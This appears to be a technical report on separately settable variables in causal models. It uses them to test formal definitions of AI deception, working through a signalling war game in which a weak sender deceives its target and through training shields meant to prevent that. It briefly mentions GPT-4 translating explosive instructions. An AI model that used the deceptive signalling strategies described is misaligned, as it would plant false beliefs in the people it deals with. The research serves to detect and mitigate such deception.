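# Separately settable variables in causal models of AI deception

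## What it means to set variables separately

A causal model of deception is a small mathematical description of a speaker, a listener and the subject they are discussing. It contains variables for what the speaker says, what the speaker and listener believe, and whether the claim is true, and equations for how some of these depend on others. AI safety researchers use such models to define exactly when an AI system has deceived someone rather than made a mistake. Their definitions depend on what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a customer would still have bought a car if a sales chatbot had said nothing about the brakes.

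To answer a causal question, one changes a variable in the model and works out what follows. This method fails if, by definition, one variable cannot change unless another changes with it. For example, a model might have one variable for "the assistant recommends the car" and another for "the assistant recommends the car warmly". The assistant cannot recommend the car warmly without recommending it, so the model allows an impossible combination of values. Any calculation that uses that combination gives a worthless answer. Independent manipulability is the requirement that every combination of the variables' individual values be possible. Violations are harder to spot when the variables represent beliefs, statements and truth than in this example.

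### Models, interventions and games

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of others. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2010) uses a forest fire as an example. Three variables, each equal to 1 or 0, represent whether lightning strikes (L), whether an arsonist drops a lit match (ML), and whether the forest burns (F). If either event is enough to start a fire, the equation is F = max(L, ML); if a fire needs both, it is F = min(L, ML). The equals sign works in only one direction, like an assignment in a programming language. The values of L and ML determine F, but a fire that starts in some other way implies nothing about lightning or matches.

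The factors that determine whether lightning strikes and whether the arsonist drops his match lie outside the model. Halpern and Hitchcock represent them with background variables, which they call exogenous. A setting is one assignment of values to all the background variables. The forest example has four settings: lightning and a match, lightning only, a match only, and neither. Because the model has no causal loops, each setting determines a single value for every variable.

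An intervention sets a variable from outside by replacing its equation with a constant and leaving the other equations unchanged. If lightning strikes (L = 1) and the arsonist drops his match (ML = 1), either is enough to start a forest fire. Setting ML to 0 gives F = max(1, 0) = 1, so the forest still burns. It doesn't burn if both L and ML are set to 0. Interventions also show the direction of a dependence. Low air pressure lowers a barometer's reading, but pushing the needle up doesn't change the air pressure.

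A structural causal game adds agents to a structural causal model. Some of its variables are decisions, some are utilities, which the agents try to maximize, and the rest are chance variables with ordinary equations. The following example is original to this report. A farmer hires a contractor to burn brush. The chance variable D is 1 if the day is dry and 0 if it is wet, and one day in four is dry. The decision B is 1 if the contractor burns the brush and 0 if he doesn't. The neighboring woods catch fire (F = 1) only if he burns the brush on a dry day, so F = min(B, D). The utility U is his pay in thousands, which is 2 for burning the brush, less 10 if the woods catch fire, so U = 2B − 10F.

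A decision variable has no equation until the agent adopts a policy, which is a rule for choosing based on what he observes. The contractor observes only the weather, so he has four possible policies.

| Policy | Pay on a wet day (chance 3/4) | Pay on a dry day (chance 1/4) | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never burn | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Burn only when wet | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Burn only when dry | 0 | −8 | −2 |
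| Always burn | 2 | −8 | −0.5 |

The policy and the setting together determine every variable. Under "burn only when wet", a dry day gives B = 0, F = 0 and U = 0. A trespasser who lights the brush on that day sets B to 1 from outside. The day stays dry and the other equations still hold, so F = 1 and U = −8. If lightning sets the wood alight instead, F = 1 and U = −10, but B stays at 0 because the contractor decides by the weather, not by whether the wood is burning.

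All eight combinations of D, B and F are possible, including several that the equations never produce by themselves. Lightning can burn the wood on a wet day beside untouched brush, and a fire crew can save the wood on a dry day when the brush is alight. U can take four values (0, 2, −8 and −10), which makes 8 × 4 = 32 combinations of the four variables. If U is money that changes hands, all 32 are possible, because the formula then describes a process that somebody could interrupt. A clerk can always pay the wrong sum, for example. If "U" is only a name for the number 2B − 10F, the same formula is a definition, and 24 of the 32 combinations contradict it. U is then a derived variable, meaning that its value follows by definition from the values of others. A utility that merely scores outcomes can stay in a game without harm, since nothing else in the game depends on it, but it doesn't belong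 among the variables that a modeller proposes to set.

Halpern and Hitchcock's distinction between equations and variables explains why variables need their own rules. Once the modeller has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations among them are correct, and experiments can in principle check those equations. The choice of variables is partly subjective, and there is no uniquely correct list. Experiments therefore cannot rule out a variable that does not belong in the model in the same way that they can rule out a wrong equation.

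### From distinct events to separate variables

The requirement began as a restriction on causes. On a counterfactual theory of causation, such as the one the philosopher David Lewis defended, roughly, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. This simple version counts too many things as causes. If a man had not spoken, he would not have spoken loudly, yet his speaking does not cause his speaking loudly. Lewis therefore held that cause and effect must be distinct events, which rules out identical events. In a 2000 passage that Woodward quotes in *Downward Causation and Levels*, he also rules out events that overlap or imply one another. For example, speaking a whole sentence does not cause the speaking of its first half.

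Woodward, a philosopher of science who analyses causation in terms of interventions, accepts the worry but rejects the vocabulary of parts and implications. The voltage across a nerve cell's membrane belongs to the whole membrane, and it affects how well the channels that let charged particles through conduct, even though those channels are parts of the membrane. On his view, causes and effects are variables, whereas wholes and parts are things, so it is hard to say what "the conductance is part of the voltage" could mean. He replaces overlap with a condition he calls independent fixability. A set of variables satisfies it if interventions could set each variable to any value it can take individually, while independent interventions set the others to any values they can take individually.

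Let R(X) be the range of a variable X, the set of values it can take. For variables X₁, …, Xₙ, the product R(X₁) × … × R(Xₙ) contains every way of picking one value for each. Setting the variables separately requires every combination in this product to be possible.

Woodward uses "possible" in a wide sense that covers what the logical, mathematical, semantic and certain structural relations among the variables permit, not only what could come about causally. He admits that the condition relies on a prior understanding of this kind of possibility and does not explain it. The condition has us use that understanding to judge whether particular values of the variables can occur together.

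It matters that Woodward's condition covers the whole set of variables at once. Lewis's rule concerns two events. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, defines distinctness for two variables. Weslake (2024), in *Exclusion Excluded*, requires that interventions be able to set every *proper* subset of a model's variables to every combination of values, which always leaves out at least one variable. A toy case (own working) shows the difference. Take two switches, each up or down, and a third variable for whether the switches match. Any two of the three variables can take any combination of values. For example, the left switch can be up with a match or without one, depending on the right switch. But only four of the eight combinations of all three are possible. Read literally, the pairwise rule and Weslake's condition both allow this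 model, and only Woodward's condition rules it out.

Weslake takes his condition from the interventionist test for a direct cause, on which X directly causes Y if some intervention on X changes Y while all the model's other variables stay at some combination of values. If the right switch stays up and the left one is flipped down, the switches no longer match. The left switch then passes as a cause of the match, although the only change besides the flip is that a description of the switches is no longer true. Weslake says he wants only variables unconnected by metaphysical necessity (necessity that comes from what things are, not just from the laws of nature) to be candidates for causal relations. That motive supports Woodward's version, which applies to the whole set of variables, so "independent manipulability" will mean Woodward's version from here on.

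The same test also explains why every combination of values is required. Showing that X directly causes Y takes only one suitable combination of the other variables, so a modeller interested in a single causal claim could manage with fewer than all the combinations. Some philosophers do build models whose variables can't all be set separately. But a model's equations have to cover every combination, whether or not the modeller cares about it.

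### Martha says "hello"

Halpern and Hitchcock turn Lewis's restriction into a rule about models. For example, let H₁ be 1 if Martha says "hello" and 0 if not, and let H₂ be 1 if she says "hello" loudly and 0 if not. A model with both variables allows the intervention H₁ = 0, H₂ = 1, in which Martha does not say "hello" and yet says it loudly. Halpern and Hitchcock call this intervention "meaningless" and conclude that values of different variables should not stand for logically related events. In Lewis's theory the restriction looks like a patch added to prevent silly verdicts, but structural models provide a reason for it. They exist to give the effects of interventions, and this intervention cannot have any.

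Their formal definition makes the damage easy to trace. The equation for a variable is a function of all the other variables, defined for every combination of their values. Suppose (own working) that a child sleeps next door, and that W is 1 if the child wakes. Loud greetings wake the child and quiet ones do not. Two different equations fit these facts equally well:

- W = H₂
- W = min(H₁, H₂)

The two equations agree for silence (W = 0), a quiet "hello" (W = 0) and a loud one (W = 1). They differ only at H₁ = 0, H₂ = 1, where W = H₂ gives 1 and the other equation gives 0. To test whether H₁ is a direct cause of W, we hold H₂ at 1 and change H₁ from 1 to 0. The child still wakes under W = H₂, so saying "hello" has no direct effect on the child, but the child sleeps under the other equation, so there it does. Whether saying "hello" has a direct effect therefore depends on a number that no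 fact about Martha, the child or the wall between them could settle. This arbitrariness is much worse than a modeller's freedom to choose variables.

The same problem arises in deception. Let φ be a proposition, a true-or-false claim about the values of the causal model's variables, such as "the brakes work". Let A be 1 if an AI system asserts φ, and let C be 1 if it asserts φ confidently. An investigator may want to know whether the assertion or the confidence persuaded the customer, and may try to find out by removing the assertion and keeping the confidence. This is impossible because the system cannot assert φ confidently without asserting it, so C cannot be 1 when A is 0.

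| A: asserts φ | C: asserts φ confidently | Possible? | One variable S instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes: the system does not assert φ | S = 0, no assertion |
| 1 | 0 | Yes: the system asserts φ with a hedge | S = 1, hedged |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | S = 2, confident |
| 0 | 1 | No, by definition | (no value) |

The last column of the table (own working) gives the repair, which replaces A and C with one variable S. S has three values because only three combinations of A and C are possible. The equation for the customer's decision now has three possible inputs, each describing a conversation that could take place. The investigator can still ask the original question, in a better form. Going from S = 0 to S = 1 shows the effect of a hedged assertion, and going from S = 1 to S = 2 shows what the confidence adds.

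S follows a pattern from Halpern and Hitchcock's paper, though they use it for a different problem. A homeowner finds his front door stuck. A solid push will open it, but any push sets off the alarm. A variable for "solid push or not" cannot distinguish a normal push from no push, so they give the push three values: none, normal and solid.

With a three-valued variable, the modeller must also specify what an instruction means. "Make the system assert φ" could mean setting S = 1 or S = 2. If the customer buys only on a confident assertion, the two settings have different effects, so the instruction is an ambiguous intervention. Woodward excludes such manipulations from his account of causation because a cause must have the same effect, or the same probability distribution over effects, however one brings it about.

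A modeller might prefer two variables, one for whether the system asserts φ and one for the assertion's tone. This creates a related difficulty, because the tone variable has no value when the system doesn't assert φ. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a similar problem with a variable for whether a man called Jones dies shortly before his eightieth birthday or lives on. Both values presuppose that Jones was born, so if the model also has a variable for his birth, the variable for his death has no value when he was never born.

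### Values that exclude one another

The rule about different variables has a converse. The values of a single variable must be logically related, in that each excludes the others. Halpern and Hitchcock call this requirement less obvious but equally important, and they use an example from the philosophical literature to show what goes wrong when it is broken. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Everyone wants to say that Suzy's throw caused the shattering and Billy's did not.

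Their model has variables for whether each child throws (ST and BT), whether each rock hits the intact bottle (SH and BH) and whether the bottle shatters (BS), with these equations:

- SH = ST
- BH = min(BT, 1 − SH)
- BS = max(SH, BH)

When both throw, Suzy's rock hits the bottle (SH = 1), Billy's doesn't (BH = 0), and the bottle shatters (BS = 1). If we stop only Suzy's throw, BH becomes 1 and the bottle still shatters. If we also hold BH at its actual value of 0, then BS = max(0, 0) = 0. The shattering therefore depends on Suzy's throw when BH is held at 0.

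Suppose a modeller replaces SH and BH with one variable H, equal to 1 if Suzy's rock hits and 0 if Billy's does, because exactly one rock hits in the actual story. The bottle shatters at both values of H. H has no value for the case in which both rocks hit, or for the case in which neither does, which is the case needed to show that Suzy's throw is the cause. With this model we cannot reach that verdict, which everyone wants, whatever equations we use.

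McDonald's *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation* lists the full set of rules that modellers tend to presuppose. The values of a variable must be mutually exclusive and exhaustive, and different variables must represent distinct things. H breaks both the exclusion and exhaustion rules. A message variable with only the values "asserts φ" and "denies φ" breaks the exhaustion rule, since a speaker can keep silent. The three values of S are both exclusive and exhaustive.

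### The joint-settings table

These rules fit together in a simple picture. If every variable's values exclude each other and exhaust the alternatives, then any situation that could arise falls into exactly one cell of the product, because it gives each variable one value and no more. Independent manipulability adds that every cell has at least one situation in it. To test a set of variables, one lists all the cells and either describes a situation that falls in each or gives the reason why none can. The result is a joint-settings table, and the table for A and C above is an example. (A row is a combination of the variables' values, and not a setting in the sense of an outcome of the background chance factors.)

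For two binary variables, Franklin-Hall's definition of distinctness amounts to the same check, that all four combinations of values are possible. In her car crash example, the road may be wet or dry and the driver angry or serene. This pair passes because all four combinations are possible. Another pair fails because it describes the car's speed twice, once as 50 or 20 miles per hour and once as over 30 or not over 30. A car going 50 is over 30 and a car going 20 is not, so two of the four combinations are impossible.

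A set of variables passes only if there is a situation for every cell, and the number of cells grows quickly. Five binary variables give 32 cells. A modeller can often fill many cells with one argument by finding, for each variable, an outside influence that affects only that variable, as lightning, the fire crew and the careless clerk did in the contractor example.

Two variables can seem related even though every combination of their values is possible. Woodward recalls an old argument that a desire to drink beer could not cause the drinking of beer, because the two were "logically connected". But people sometimes want beer and do not drink it, and sometimes drink beer they do not want, out of social obligation. All four combinations in the table occur, so desire and drinking can be cause and effect. If somebody insisted that drinking without desire does not count as drinking, one cell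 would be empty, and Woodward accepts that the relation would then not be causal. The same dispute can arise over words such as "assert" and "believe", and filling in the table at least requires the parties to say which combination they take to be impossible.

### Why a cell may be empty

The reason a cell is empty matters as much as the fact that it is empty. The simplest reason is that the values of some variables rule out values of others by meaning alone. Someone can't say "hello" loudly without saying "hello", and a number can't be 50 without being more than 30. These relations are called logical dependences. Experiments can't confirm or refute them, and no machine will ever produce the combinations they rule out.

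Cells can also be empty because one variable realises another. The positions and velocities of a gas's molecules fix its temperature, so every cell that pairs an arrangement with the wrong temperature is empty. The two are still different variables, since a vast number of arrangements give the same temperature. Philosophers call this supervenience, meaning that one thing cannot differ without a difference in another. Blanchard (2023), in *The causal efficacy of composites*, gives a version for variables, on which X supervenes on a set of variables if for every value of X some assignment of values to the set necessitates it. His example is a gun and the particles that compose it. No process can change whether the gun fires and leave all the particles as they were. The particles settle what the gun does, but many arrangements of them could have produced the same firing. Philosophers dispute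 whether to relax the requirement of separate settability for such pairs, which matters for beliefs and their physical basis. A joint-settings table shows these cells as empty either way, with the label "realisation".

A combination of values still counts as possible if only natural law excludes it. Woodward's example comes from mechanics, which treats a particle's position and momentum at one time and at a later time as separately settable, although the laws of motion exclude most pairings of the earlier values with the later ones. Franklin-Hall likewise allows distinct variables to have causal or lawful ties. Where lightning is enough for a fire, the equation F = max(L, ML) ordinarily excludes a strike without a fire. If such exclusions counted, every model with a deterministic equation would fail the requirement, which would then forbid the relations that causal models exist to describe.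 An intervention overrides the usual process, and Franklin-Hall pictures the "hand of God" coming down to alter one variable directly.

The line between law and the nature of things is not always sharp. McDonald describes two lamps on one switch, wired so that one is on when the switch is up and the other when it is down. The lamps cannot both be on while the single piece of copper wire is held fixed, so variables for the two lamps are distinct only if a second piece of wire is allowed. McDonald concludes that a model represents a situation accurately or inaccurately only relative to a range of possibilities, and so a joint-settings table has to come with a statement of what it holds fixed. The sensible choice for a table meant to support interventions is to hold fixed the meanings of the terms and the make-up of things, and to let wiring, habits and training vary, because interventions override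 those processes. Some cases are still hard, such as Halpern and Hitchcock's example of a train that can take the left or the right track, with one variable for each track. They judge these variables "arguably not independent" because a train cannot be on both tracks at once, and rewiring would not change that. They instead use variables for whether each track is blocked, which can be set in any combination.

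A combination of values can be possible even if nobody can produce it in practice. Older theories that tied causation to manipulation were criticized, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* recounts, for making causation depend too much on what human beings happen to be able to do. Woodward's account avoids this by appealing to possible interventions, which, as Baetu notes in *How interventionist accounts of causation work in experimental practice*, include ones that nobody could actually carry out. The study of nerve cells illustrates why this is the right policy. A nerve cell membrane's voltage normally changes with the currents through its channels, and the currents change with the voltage. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used a newly invented device, the voltage clamp, to hold the voltage at whatever level they chose and measure how the channels responded.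 The combinations of voltage and current they produced had been possible before the clamp existed. Engineers who cannot yet alter one state of an AI system without disturbing another may also lack the right instrument, or the two states may be linked by definition, so that no instrument could separate them. The engineers cannot tell which from failed attempts alone.

### Statistical independence and modularity

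Two other properties are easily confused with independent manipulability. The first is statistical independence, which holds between two variables when the probability of any pair of their values equals the product of the values' separate probabilities. Weather and burning are completely dependent in the case of the contractor who burns only when the day is wet (own working again). Dry days have probability 1/4 and burning has probability 3/4, so independence would give burning on a dry day a probability of 3/16, but its actual probability is 0. Burning on a dry day is still possible, because a trespasser with a match could do it. Similarly, if an AI system has never asserted a falsehood, its record contains no instance of "asserts φ, φ is false", but this doesn't show that the two variables can't be set separately.

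Independence between pairs of variables does not guarantee a full table either. Suppose two fair coin tosses set the two switches, and the third variable is whether the switches match. Any two of these variables are statistically independent, with each pair of values having probability 1/4, yet four of the table's eight cells are impossible. Independence across the whole set, with a positive probability for every value, would make every cell possible, but that condition is much stronger than the requirement.

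A model is modular if replacing any equation with a constant leaves the others intact. The definition of an intervention assumes this. The farmer in the earlier example charged the contractor even for a trespasser's fire. A fairer farmer would waive the charge once he learned who lit the fire. Forcing B to 1 would then change the rule that determines U, so the model would not be modular, even though all 32 combinations of weather, burning, fire and pay would still be possible. A model can therefore have a full table without being modular.

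The converse does hold. An empty cell always means that modularity fails somewhere, because if one could replace any equations with any constants, one could replace all of them at once and reach every cell. For example, on an evening when Martha's own equation sets H₁ = 0, she stays silent. Forcing H₂ to 1 makes her say a loud "hello", which is still a "hello", so H₁ becomes 1 and her equation no longer holds.

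## A signalling game whose variables pass the test

In a signalling game, one player, the sender, knows something the other wants to know, and the other sees only what the sender does. In an example from *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023), a worker who is either hard-working or lazy decides whether to go to university, and a firm's automated hiring system sees the degree but not the temperament. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses a war game with the same structure to test two ways of training an agent not to deceive. The variables for the sender's type, its action and the other player's response can take every combination of values, so the war game is a useful baseline for models of deception whose variables can't.

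### The war game

The sender, S, is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It observes its type, X, and chooses a signal, Dˢ, which is either to defend its position or to retreat. The other player sees the signal but not the type, and its decision, Dᵀ, is to attack or not. Sahbane and colleagues call this player the target, T, because it is the target of the deception, even though it is also the player that attacks. The payoffs are:

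- The sender gets 2 if the target does not attack, plus 1 if its action suits its type (defending when strong, retreating when weak).
- The target gets 1 if it attacks a weak sender or leaves a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise.

In the graph, arrows run from X to Dˢ and from Dˢ to Dᵀ, because the sender sees X before choosing Dˢ and the target sees Dˢ before choosing Dᵀ. Arrows also run from X, Dˢ and Dᵀ to the sender's utility Uˢ, and from X and Dᵀ to the target's utility Uᵀ. No arrow runs from X to Dᵀ, so the target can learn about the type only through the signal.

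The sender's best policy is to defend whatever its type, and the target's is to attack only if the sender retreats. These policies form a Nash equilibrium, so neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. The table (own working) gives the sender's payoff for each of its four policies against that target policy.

| Sender's policy | Payoff when strong | Payoff when weak | Average |
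|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Honest: defend when strong, retreat when weak | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Mirror image: retreat when strong, defend when weak | 0 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Always retreat | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

The target earns 0.9 on average by leaving defenders alone and would earn 0.1 by attacking them. Its plan to attack any sender that retreats does not lower its payoff, because no sender retreats. The exact probability p that the sender is strong matters little. The sender earns 2 + p by always defending and 1 + 2p by being honest, so defending is better by 1 − p. The target has reason to keep trusting the signal as long as p is at least 1/2.

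### Eight possible combinations

Type, signal and decision have two values each, and the joint-settings table below (own working) gives a situation for each of the eight combinations. Two outside influences are enough to produce them all. A garbled order can make the sender's troops act against its policy, and a superior can order the target to attack or hold back regardless of what it has seen. Both types occur by chance, although reinforcements or desertions could also change the type before play begins.

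| Type | Signal | Target's decision | Uˢ | Uᵀ | How it could come about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Defend | No attack | 3 | 1 | Equilibrium play |
| Strong | Defend | Attack | 1 | 0 | A superior orders the attack |
| Strong | Retreat | No attack | 2 | 1 | A garbled order, and a superior holds the target back |
| Strong | Retreat | Attack | 0 | 0 | A garbled order |
| Weak | Defend | No attack | 2 | 0 | Equilibrium play |
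| Weak | Defend | Attack | 0 | 1 | A superior orders the attack |
| Weak | Retreat | No attack | 3 | 0 | An honest sender, and a superior holds the target back |
| Weak | Retreat | Attack | 1 | 1 | An honest sender |

In equilibrium, the sender always defends and the target never attacks, so only two of the eight happen, though the other six are still possible.

The sender wants the target to accept the proposition φ, "the sender is strong". Sahbane and colleagues define a proposition as a Boolean formula, which combines statements about variables' values with "and", "or" and "not". Here φ is just X = strong and has no node of its own. Making φ false means setting X to weak, so no row of the table can give φ a value that contradicts X. The game also has no node for whether the signal is true. Such a node would bring back the problem of the two switches and the variable for whether they match.

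### Belief and deception as behaviour

Sahbane and colleagues apply definitions from earlier work on structural causal games that refer only to how agents behave. An agent believes φ if:

1. It acts as though it had observed that φ is true.
2. It would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false.

When the sender is weak and defends, the target does not attack. It would still not attack if it saw that the sender was strong, but it would attack if it saw that the sender was weak. It therefore falsely believes φ. When the sender is strong, the target believes φ for the same reasons, and the belief is true.

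The second condition deals with agents that would do the same thing in any case. A target under orders never to attack behaves as though it had seen a strong sender, but it would behave the same way if it had seen a weak one. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) restates the definitions and says that such an agent's belief about φ is unidentifiable from its behaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) similarly holds that a language model has a belief to the extent that treating it as an agent with that belief predicts what it does.

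The sender S deceives the target T about φ if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S does not believe φ.

The listed conditions don't require an agent to lie, or even to make a statement. Starace and colleagues consider this an advantage, as they do being able to test the conditions by changing an agent's inputs and watching what it does. They use the definition to decide which research projects are covered by their proposed safety rules for work on deceptive AI.

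The intention condition excludes misleading behaviour that happens for no reason. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit this to the user. A quarter of the time it trades and doesn't admit it. This looks like deceit, but the system failed to admit the trade because of a coin flip, not because concealment was useful. The condition likewise excludes a weak sender that defends because of a coin flip.

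### The intention test

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent were it guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to get the money. He would still burn down the garage if Alice were going to lose her car anyway, so he does not intend her to lose it.

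They add two refinements. People often act for several reasons at once. A donor may want to help, to look good and to get a tax deduction, and would keep her money if she could get only one of the three. The test therefore allows guarantees of several outcomes together, but only as many as it takes to make the alternative as good. An agent can also intend an outcome on some occasions and not on others. A spy who signals to submarines wants them to go east when the minefield is in the east and west when it is in the west. A guarantee therefore has to apply to particular settings.

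Formally, suppose an agent follows policy π, and let O be the set of variables whose outcomes are in question. The agent intentionally causes those outcomes in setting e if there is a set of variables Y that includes O, a set of settings for each variable in Y, with e among the settings for each variable in O, and an alternative policy π′ such that

E_π[U] ≤ E_π′[U, with each variable in Y held, in its chosen settings, at the value it takes under π]

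and no smaller choice of variables or settings satisfies the inequality. U is the agent's total utility and E is the average over settings. The left side is what the agent actually earns on average, and the right side is what it would earn from the alternative if the outcomes in Y came free. The alternative must come from a reference set of policies that the agent could have followed instead.

The definition covers models with one decision, so for the war game we hold the target's policy fixed and give Dᵀ an ordinary equation, under which the target attacks if the sender retreats and otherwise doesn't. Only the sender's type is left to chance, so there are two settings, strong and weak. The sender's actual policy earns 2.9. The table (own working) shows what the honest policy would earn under each possible guarantee of "no attack".

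| Settings with "no attack" guaranteed | Honest policy's average | At least 2.9? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | No |
| Strong only | 2.8 | No |
| Weak only | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 3 = 3.0 | Yes |
| Both | 3.0 | Yes, but the guarantee is larger than necessary |

Relative to honesty, then, the sender intends "no attack" only when it is weak. A strong sender defends under either policy and the target doesn't attack it, so guaranteeing "no attack" in that setting adds nothing. The sender wouldn't choose either of the other two policies even if the target could never attack, since retreating only when strong would earn 2.0 and always retreating 2.1. Sahbane and colleagues reach their conclusion more quickly by fixing the target's policy to "never attack" and noting that the sender would then choose honesty. Their argument is correct, but it doesn't show in which setting the sender has the intention.

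The weak sender therefore meets the first condition for deception. The target's false belief meets the second, and the sender does not believe φ, because it has seen that it is weak. (The paper says here that the sender does not believe "X = weak", which looks like a slip for "strong".) So the sender deceives the target in one round out of ten.

The figure of 3.0 depends on a combination that neither policy produces, in which a weak sender retreats and the target does not attack. If that combination were impossible, the sender's payoff in it would be meaningless, and so would the comparison with 2.9. The eight-row table is needed in practice because a definition of deception that depends on guarantees has to use rows that ordinary play never reaches.

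### What the graph alone can show

Ward and colleagues also prove that, whatever the payoffs, an agent can intend an outcome only if the graph has a directed path from its decision through the outcome to its utility. For any graph with such a path, the agent intends the outcome under some equations and probabilities, but the path alone does not establish the intention.

In the war game, the path Dˢ → Dᵀ → Uˢ allows the sender to intend the target's decision. No path leads from Dˢ to X, so the sender can't intend its own type. The sender's signal affects the target's utility, which falls from 1 to 0 when a weak sender defends instead of retreating. But no arrow leads from Uᵀ to Uˢ, so the target's loss is a side effect, as in the example of Alice's car.

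### Guarantees in practice

A second version of the test doesn't use utility variables. An agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy when somebody guarantees the outcome before it chooses. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes interventions made before agents choose their policies, which they can adapt to, from interventions made afterwards, which they can't. The superior's orders in the eight-row table are the second kind.

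Ward and colleagues tried this version on GPT-4 by writing the guarantee into the prompt. When told to make the user say "banana", GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user had already said "banana", but continued when the user had said "apple".

Another trial went less well. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused once the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken at face value, the refusal means that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues offer two readings. The model may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or the name may have changed how it weighed being helpful against being harmless. On either reading, the added sentence changed more than whether the user knew how to make C-4, which was the outcome it was supposed to guarantee. The user's knowledge and the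 model's recognition of the recipe can be set separately, but this sentence set both at once.

### Do the utility nodes pass?

The eight-row table lists the utilities but does not treat them as variables to set. If we include them, Uˢ has four possible values and Uᵀ has two, which gives 8 × 4 × 2 = 64 combinations. The payoff rules produce only eight of these. As with the contractor's pay, the other 56 are possible if somebody hands over the payoffs, but not if a utility is only a score.

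Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to include only variables that are logically independent and that they know how to measure and set. Whether their own actor-critic example follows this advice depends on whether its utilities are read as definitions or as stored numbers. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, a critic lists the reward it expects from each action and an actor picks an action. The actor's utility is Y = Q(A), the entry in the critic's list Q for the chosen action A. The critic's utility is W = −(R − Y)², which penalises the gap between that entry and the actual reward R. If the list is (3, 5), the actor picks the second action and the reward is 4, then Y = 5 and W = −1. If Y is simply defined as the chosen entry, it could not be 3 here. But a running program can store Y and W as numbers that the learning rule reads, and a programmer can overwrite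 them. Kenton and colleagues need Y and W to be stored numbers because they identify agents by changing how a variable responds to its causes and seeing whether a policy adapts.

The intention test lets O contain any of the model's variables, including the agent's own utility and its own decision. Both come out as intended in the war game (own working):

- **Utility.** A weak sender earns 2 by defending and 1 by being honest. If we guarantee it the 2, the honest policy averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9, which equals the left side of the inequality.
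- **Decision.** If we guarantee that a weak sender defends, the honest policy turns into always defending, and the average is again 2.9.

These verdicts follow from how the test is constructed. Guaranteeing an agent all the utility it gets from π makes any alternative as good as π, so an agent always intends some of its own utility relative to a worse alternative. The finding that the sender intends to defend and to profit is therefore true but uninformative. It doesn't undermine the definition of deception, which concerns only the target's decision.

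Utility nodes can also cause a less obvious problem, because the set Y may contain more than the outcome in question. In an example worked out for this report, the sender's utility is split into two nodes, N, worth 2 if the target does not attack, and M, worth 1 if the sender's action suits its type. The test compares always defending with the mirror-image policy, under which a strong sender retreats and a weak one defends, while guaranteeing both "no attack" and M = 1 in the strong setting. A strong sender then still gets 2 + 1 = 3 and a weak one gets 2, for an average of 2.9. Neither guarantee is enough by itself, since the average would be 2.0 with only "no attack" and 1.1 with only M = 1. The test therefore counts "no attack" as intended in the strong setting as well, which it does not do for any alternative policy when the sender has a single utility node.

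If a paymaster hands out the bonus M, this verdict is reasonable. A strong sender has two rewards for defending, and the paymaster could give the bonus to a strong sender that retreats. But if M is only a name for "the action suits the type", a strong sender that retreats can't have M = 1. M is then just a renamed version of the variable for whether two switches match, and the new verdict depends on an impossible combination of values. The sender still doesn't count as deceiving anyone when it is strong, because φ is true then, but a definition that used intention without requiring φ to be false would give the wrong verdict.

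A modeller can avoid this by keeping scores out of Y or out of the model. Kenton and colleagues point out that "utility" is a relative label. If the modeller leaves out a utility variable, their method labels the variables that feed into it as utilities instead.

### Checking every setting

Sahbane and colleagues turned the three-part definition into an algorithm. It takes a game, the players' policies, a reference policy to compare with the sender's, and a proposition φ. For each setting, it checks whether the sender intends to cause the target's decision, whether each player believes φ, and whether φ is true. It returns "deceptive" if at least one setting meets all the conditions, as the weak setting does in the war game.

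They used the algorithm as a shield during training. The sender starts with a policy that is known to be safe, and adopts a better one only if the algorithm finds no deception. They compared this with path-specific objectives, an earlier method that cuts the arrow from Dˢ to Dᵀ during training so that the sender can't learn to influence the target at all.

Their second game shows the difference between the methods. A number X is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and a second variable Y is 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The sender sees both and names a number, and the target bets on the value of X. The sender gains when the target bets correctly, but when Y = 1 it gains more if the target bets on the next number up (0 follows 2). So the sender is tempted to name X when Y = 0 and the next number when Y = 1. The target should still bet on the number the sender names, since that number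 is X nine times out of ten.

| Training method | War game | Number game |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | Deceptive, highest payoff | Deceptive, highest payoff |
| Path-specific objectives | Honest, best honest payoff | Not deceptive, but learns nothing |
| Shielding | Honest, best honest payoff | Honest, best honest payoff |

In the number game, the sender can earn only by influencing the target, so if we cut the arrow, the sender has nothing to learn. The intention test also gives the expected result here (own working). If a correct bet is worth a to the sender and the tempting one is worth b, the deceptive policy earns 0.9a + 0.1b. The honest policy earns the same if we guarantee the tempting bets in all three settings with Y = 1, and less if we leave any out.

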